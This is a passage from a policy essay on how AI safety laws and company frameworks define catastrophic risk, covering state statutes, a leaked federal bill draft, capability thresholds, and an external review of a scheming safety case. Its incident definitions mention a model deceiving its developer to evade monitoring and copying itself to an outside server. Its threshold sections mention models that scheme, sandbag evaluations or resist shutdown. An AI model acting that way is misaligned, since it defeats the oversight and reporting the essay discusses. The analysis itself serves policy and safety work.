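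| A model helps with a chemical attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 40 | Yes | No |
| An AI running a power grid makes a mistake, and 500 people die | Probably not | Yes |
| An AI attack kills 40 people and does $900 million in damage | No | No |

The third row matters most to anyone using the panel's forecasts to assess these laws. Errors in critical infrastructure were one of the two causes forecasters mentioned most often, so the panel's probability includes events the laws probably don't cover.

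The laws join the two conditions with "or" and never add them together, so $20 million is not really a price per death. In the last row, 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would come to $1.7 billion at that rate, well above the threshold, but they meet neither condition. A legislature that wanted a true exchange rate between deaths and damage would have to write a combined scale and defend the dollar value it put on a life.

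### From a defined event to a duty

In the three state laws, the definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what companies have to write about. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly report to a state agency on the risks of models it uses internally. These duties apply whether or not a catastrophe has occurred. None of the laws forbids a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

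Whether this duty applies depends on the developer's size, measured in computing power and revenue, and not on how dangerous its model is. This makes the rule easy to apply, because a company can check its size beforehand. But among companies above the computing threshold, a small one with a dangerous model has fewer obligations than a large one with a harmless model. Companies below the threshold have no framework or reporting duties.

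A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. In California, the attorney general can then seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California penalises a developer for breaking its own rules but not for missing any standard shared with other companies. A company therefore takes less legal risk if it promises less.

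A different duty begins with a "critical safety incident". This includes the harm from an actual catastrophe, but two other kinds of incident need much less:

- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes at least one death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

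The second kind requires no harm. For example, a developer might have to report that a model hid its activity from the monitoring system and copied itself to an outside server. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority.

These reports could also help forecasters. California must publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. "How many incidents will California's 2029 report include?" would be a good proxy question because it has an official source and a fixed date. But the summaries will be anonymous, so a resolver could not use them to confirm a particular incident. A rising count might also only mean that companies had become better at noticing problems.

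### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 the same numbers appeared in a proposal that would give them a very different job. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes it, the government could block a model's release or use only if all of these conditions were met:

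- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- it comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. It would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

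Early news reports misstated the draft's threshold. The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* leaves out injuries, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) refers to "killing or injuring" without the word "serious". An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 45 would meet the draft's threshold but not the one in the headline. An attack that caused only 51 minor injuries would meet Bloomberg's version but neither of the others.

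The numbers match those in the state laws, but "imminent" has replaced "material", and that change could matter more than any number. A 20% chance that a model helps someone kill a million people within three years is certainly a material risk, but if nobody knows of a planned attack, a court might well decide that it isn't imminent. A gradual loss of human control might never be imminent, since no week would look much more dangerous than the last.

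In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

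Calvin's objection fits the formula for deciding when to declare a species extinct. The probability required before acting is A/(A + B), where A is the harm from acting wrongly and B is the harm from wrongly failing to act. A court that ignored B would demand certainty before it blocked anything. Judges probably wouldn't go that far, because the department would have to prove an imminent danger to more than 50 people before they weighed the harms. But the wording does push them toward requiring more certainty.

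Critics also objected that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

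Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. That revision would address part of the complaint about state laws but would not change the word "imminent" or the court's instructions. According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

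The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helps explain the draft. The draft would have required the department to show a court an imminent risk above the threshold, which would have been difficult if Anthropic was right that no jailbreak of concern had led to harm. A company can reasonably want protection from orders like that. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic now fears having rules enforced against it more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

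Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports a simpler accusation from some critics, that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, replies that a threshold for blocking a model doesn't declare smaller harms acceptable. That seems right, because a minimum for one government power doesn't make everything below it legal. Neely gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a test that courts can enforce, but worries that a regulated company will tend to set a standard it can meet.

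### What the companies' own thresholds measure

The state laws require each large developer to define its own capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it could pose a catastrophic risk. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds that three leading companies had published as of July 2026.

| Company and level | What triggers it | What it measures |
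|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | It gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm |
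| Anthropic | No threshold | – |

Anthropic's earlier policy described AI-enabled cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold, and in February 2026 the company dropped the category without having set one. It still tests for cyberattack abilities, but it has not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result.

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but a model could reach one and not the other. A model that can automate an attack on a well-defended company meets OpenAI's test regardless of who has access to it. But if only 30 vetted security firms can use the model, the expected harm may be small, and it may not reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

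Company definitions also differ from the law in scale. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would fall well short of that, but its death toll would be ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. The law requires OpenAI to plan for such an attack, so companies can't rely on their own definitions alone.

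Companies' published frameworks don't always specify what happens when a threshold is reached. Of the 12 that the testing group METR catalogued in 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

### A safety case without a definition

Google DeepMind has also published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the safety case never defines "severe harm".

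Another Google DeepMind paper had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which ones qualify. One company shouldn't make that decision for everyone, but it can state which scale of harm its argument covers without claiming that society agrees. The reviewers could not assess the argument without knowing that scale, so they adopted their own definition, a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

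The choice affects whether the argument succeeds. One of its premises is that people under ordinary company oversight can't cause severe harm. From this, Google DeepMind infers that an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans. The reviewers answered with two accidents:

- In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
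- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Neither the CrowdStrike accident nor Knight Capital's loss required stealth. The CrowdStrike accident is a strong counterexample if severe harm starts at $1 billion. If severe harm has to "significantly harm humanity", the accident probably doesn't count, so it doesn't refute the premise. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which doesn't meet even the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

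The reviewers' definition is also imprecise, because a range of 100–1,000 deaths doesn't specify whether an incident that kills 300 people is severe. The range may reflect disagreement in the literature they drew on, but someone resolving a forecast would need a single number.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check, with each company free to be stricter. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they propose starting from expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the average damage when one does. AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and without it:

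added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance of success and h the damage per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without. The method goes through four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. **Scenario.** Criminals attack medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
2. **Baseline.** Without AI they make 10,000 attempts a year. If 2% succeed and each success does $2 million in damage, the expected harm is $400 million.
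3. **Added harm.** With AI they make 15,000 attempts and 6% succeed, for an expected harm of $1.8 billion. AI has added $1.4 billion.
4. **Indicator.** Researchers find a test that predicts the success rate. Say a model that never completes a simulated attack leaves the real success rate at 2%, and each further 10% of trials it completes adds one percentage point.

If policymakers will accept at most $1 billion of added harm a year, the success rate has to stay below about 4.7%. A 4.7% success rate corresponds to completing about 27% of the simulated attacks on this test, so 27% becomes the capability threshold. Anyone who thinks 27% is wrong can dispute a particular assumption, such as the damage per attack.

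Whether a model exceeds the limit also depends on how the company releases it. If limiting access to vetted customers cuts the added harm to 30% of what public access would cause, the $1.4 billion in the example falls to $420 million. The model would then be above the limit if released to the public but below it if released only to vetted customers.

For real cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would stay below $1 billion of added harm only if restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow, which implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The 90% range for the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 1.5% would rise to about 7.5% at the low end and fall to about 0.75% at the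 high end. They acknowledge that most of the other inputs are their own illustrative guesses. In their calculation, public access would exceed the $1 billion limit across the whole baseline range, but whether vetted access would also exceed it depends on those guesses.

Anterola and colleagues note that comparing these totals with the $1 billion in state law is also misleading. Their totals are annual, while the legal figure applies to one incident. In the ransomware example, 900 successful attacks do $1.8 billion of damage, but each does only about $2 million, far below the legal threshold. Conversely, a one in 1,000 chance each year of a single $200 billion attack adds only $200 million in expected annual harm, but the state laws would cover it if a one in 1,000 chance is material. A regulator who considered only expected harm could miss the rare disasters that people usually mean by catastrophe.

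Lock-in is even harder to include because the formula requires a unit of harm, and there is no agreed way to measure a permanent loss of control in such a unit.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. They don't estimate harm for AI that automates AI research, but suggest measuring the normal pace of AI progress and adding safeguards if a model clearly breaks the trend.

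Their lowest cyber threshold is whether a model can complete an entire simulated 32-step attack on a company network, so it doesn't rely on the dollar estimates either. The first models to do this were GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. Regulators could act on that change without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, much as a fire inspector can require a second exit without estimating the chance of a fire. This works when the dangerous ability is easy to recognise, but deciding how much to spend on safeguards still requires an estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be.

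### Arbitrary lines, gaming and notice

The most common objection to numerical thresholds is that they are arbitrary. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that New York's original bill set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. The amended act uses California's figure of more than 50, so it covers an event with 60 casualties that the original bill would have excluded, although nothing about AI had changed to justify the difference. Inflation will also erode the $1 billion threshold. At 3% a year, it would be worth about $550 million in today's dollars after 20 years, and the implied value of a casualty would fall from $20 million to $11 million.

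Anterola and colleagues tried to avoid an arbitrary threshold by choosing zero. Their rule applies when a model's rate of completing the simulated attack is "distinguishable from zero". They require the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of rates consistent with the results, to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't trigger the rule. But the lower end of the interval they chose, known as Clopper–Pearson, is above zero after a single success (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so one lucky attempt can still trigger it. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would work better, since that would take three successes in ten, but someone would have to justify choosing 5%.

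Companies can also game a threshold. If a model's true completion rate is 2%, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100, so a company could improve its odds of staying below the threshold by running only ten. It could also limit how long the model works on each attempt. Models performed up to 59% better when researchers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model processes. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers to fix the number of attempts and the token limit in advance. This would prevent the crudest manipulation, but a company could still train a model to do badly on this simulation without making it less dangerous.

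Forecasts become less reliable when they are used to trigger decisions. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that a panel thinks has at least a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A panellist who wants the model released then has a reason to answer 4%, and one who wants it blocked has a reason to answer 6%. Scoring the forecasts can't fully correct this, because once a model is blocked, nobody can find out whether releasing it would have caused a disaster, and the forecasts that led to the block can't be scored.

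These are good reasons to choose thresholds carefully, but without thresholds, a company that must avoid "unreasonable danger" can't know beforehand whether its next model is legal, and an official can call almost anything dangerous. SB 53's provisions for updating its size thresholds reflect this concern. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training a model if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

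That review doesn't extend to the 50 casualties, the $1 billion or the list of what a model must do. Keeping these fixed gives companies certainty, but only the legislature can then add a danger it overlooked. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with required transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency still depends on a definition, though, because companies have to disclose only the risks it covers.

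A legislature could write the harms into the statute and let an agency revise the tests that indicate them, with several months' notice before each change. Companies would know which test applied to their next model, and the agency could replace a test that developers had learned to pass. The agency could also add a test for whether a model resists shutdown. But unless the statute listed permanent loss of control as a harm, a model that failed this test without endangering anyone's life or property might still not count as a catastrophic risk under the law.
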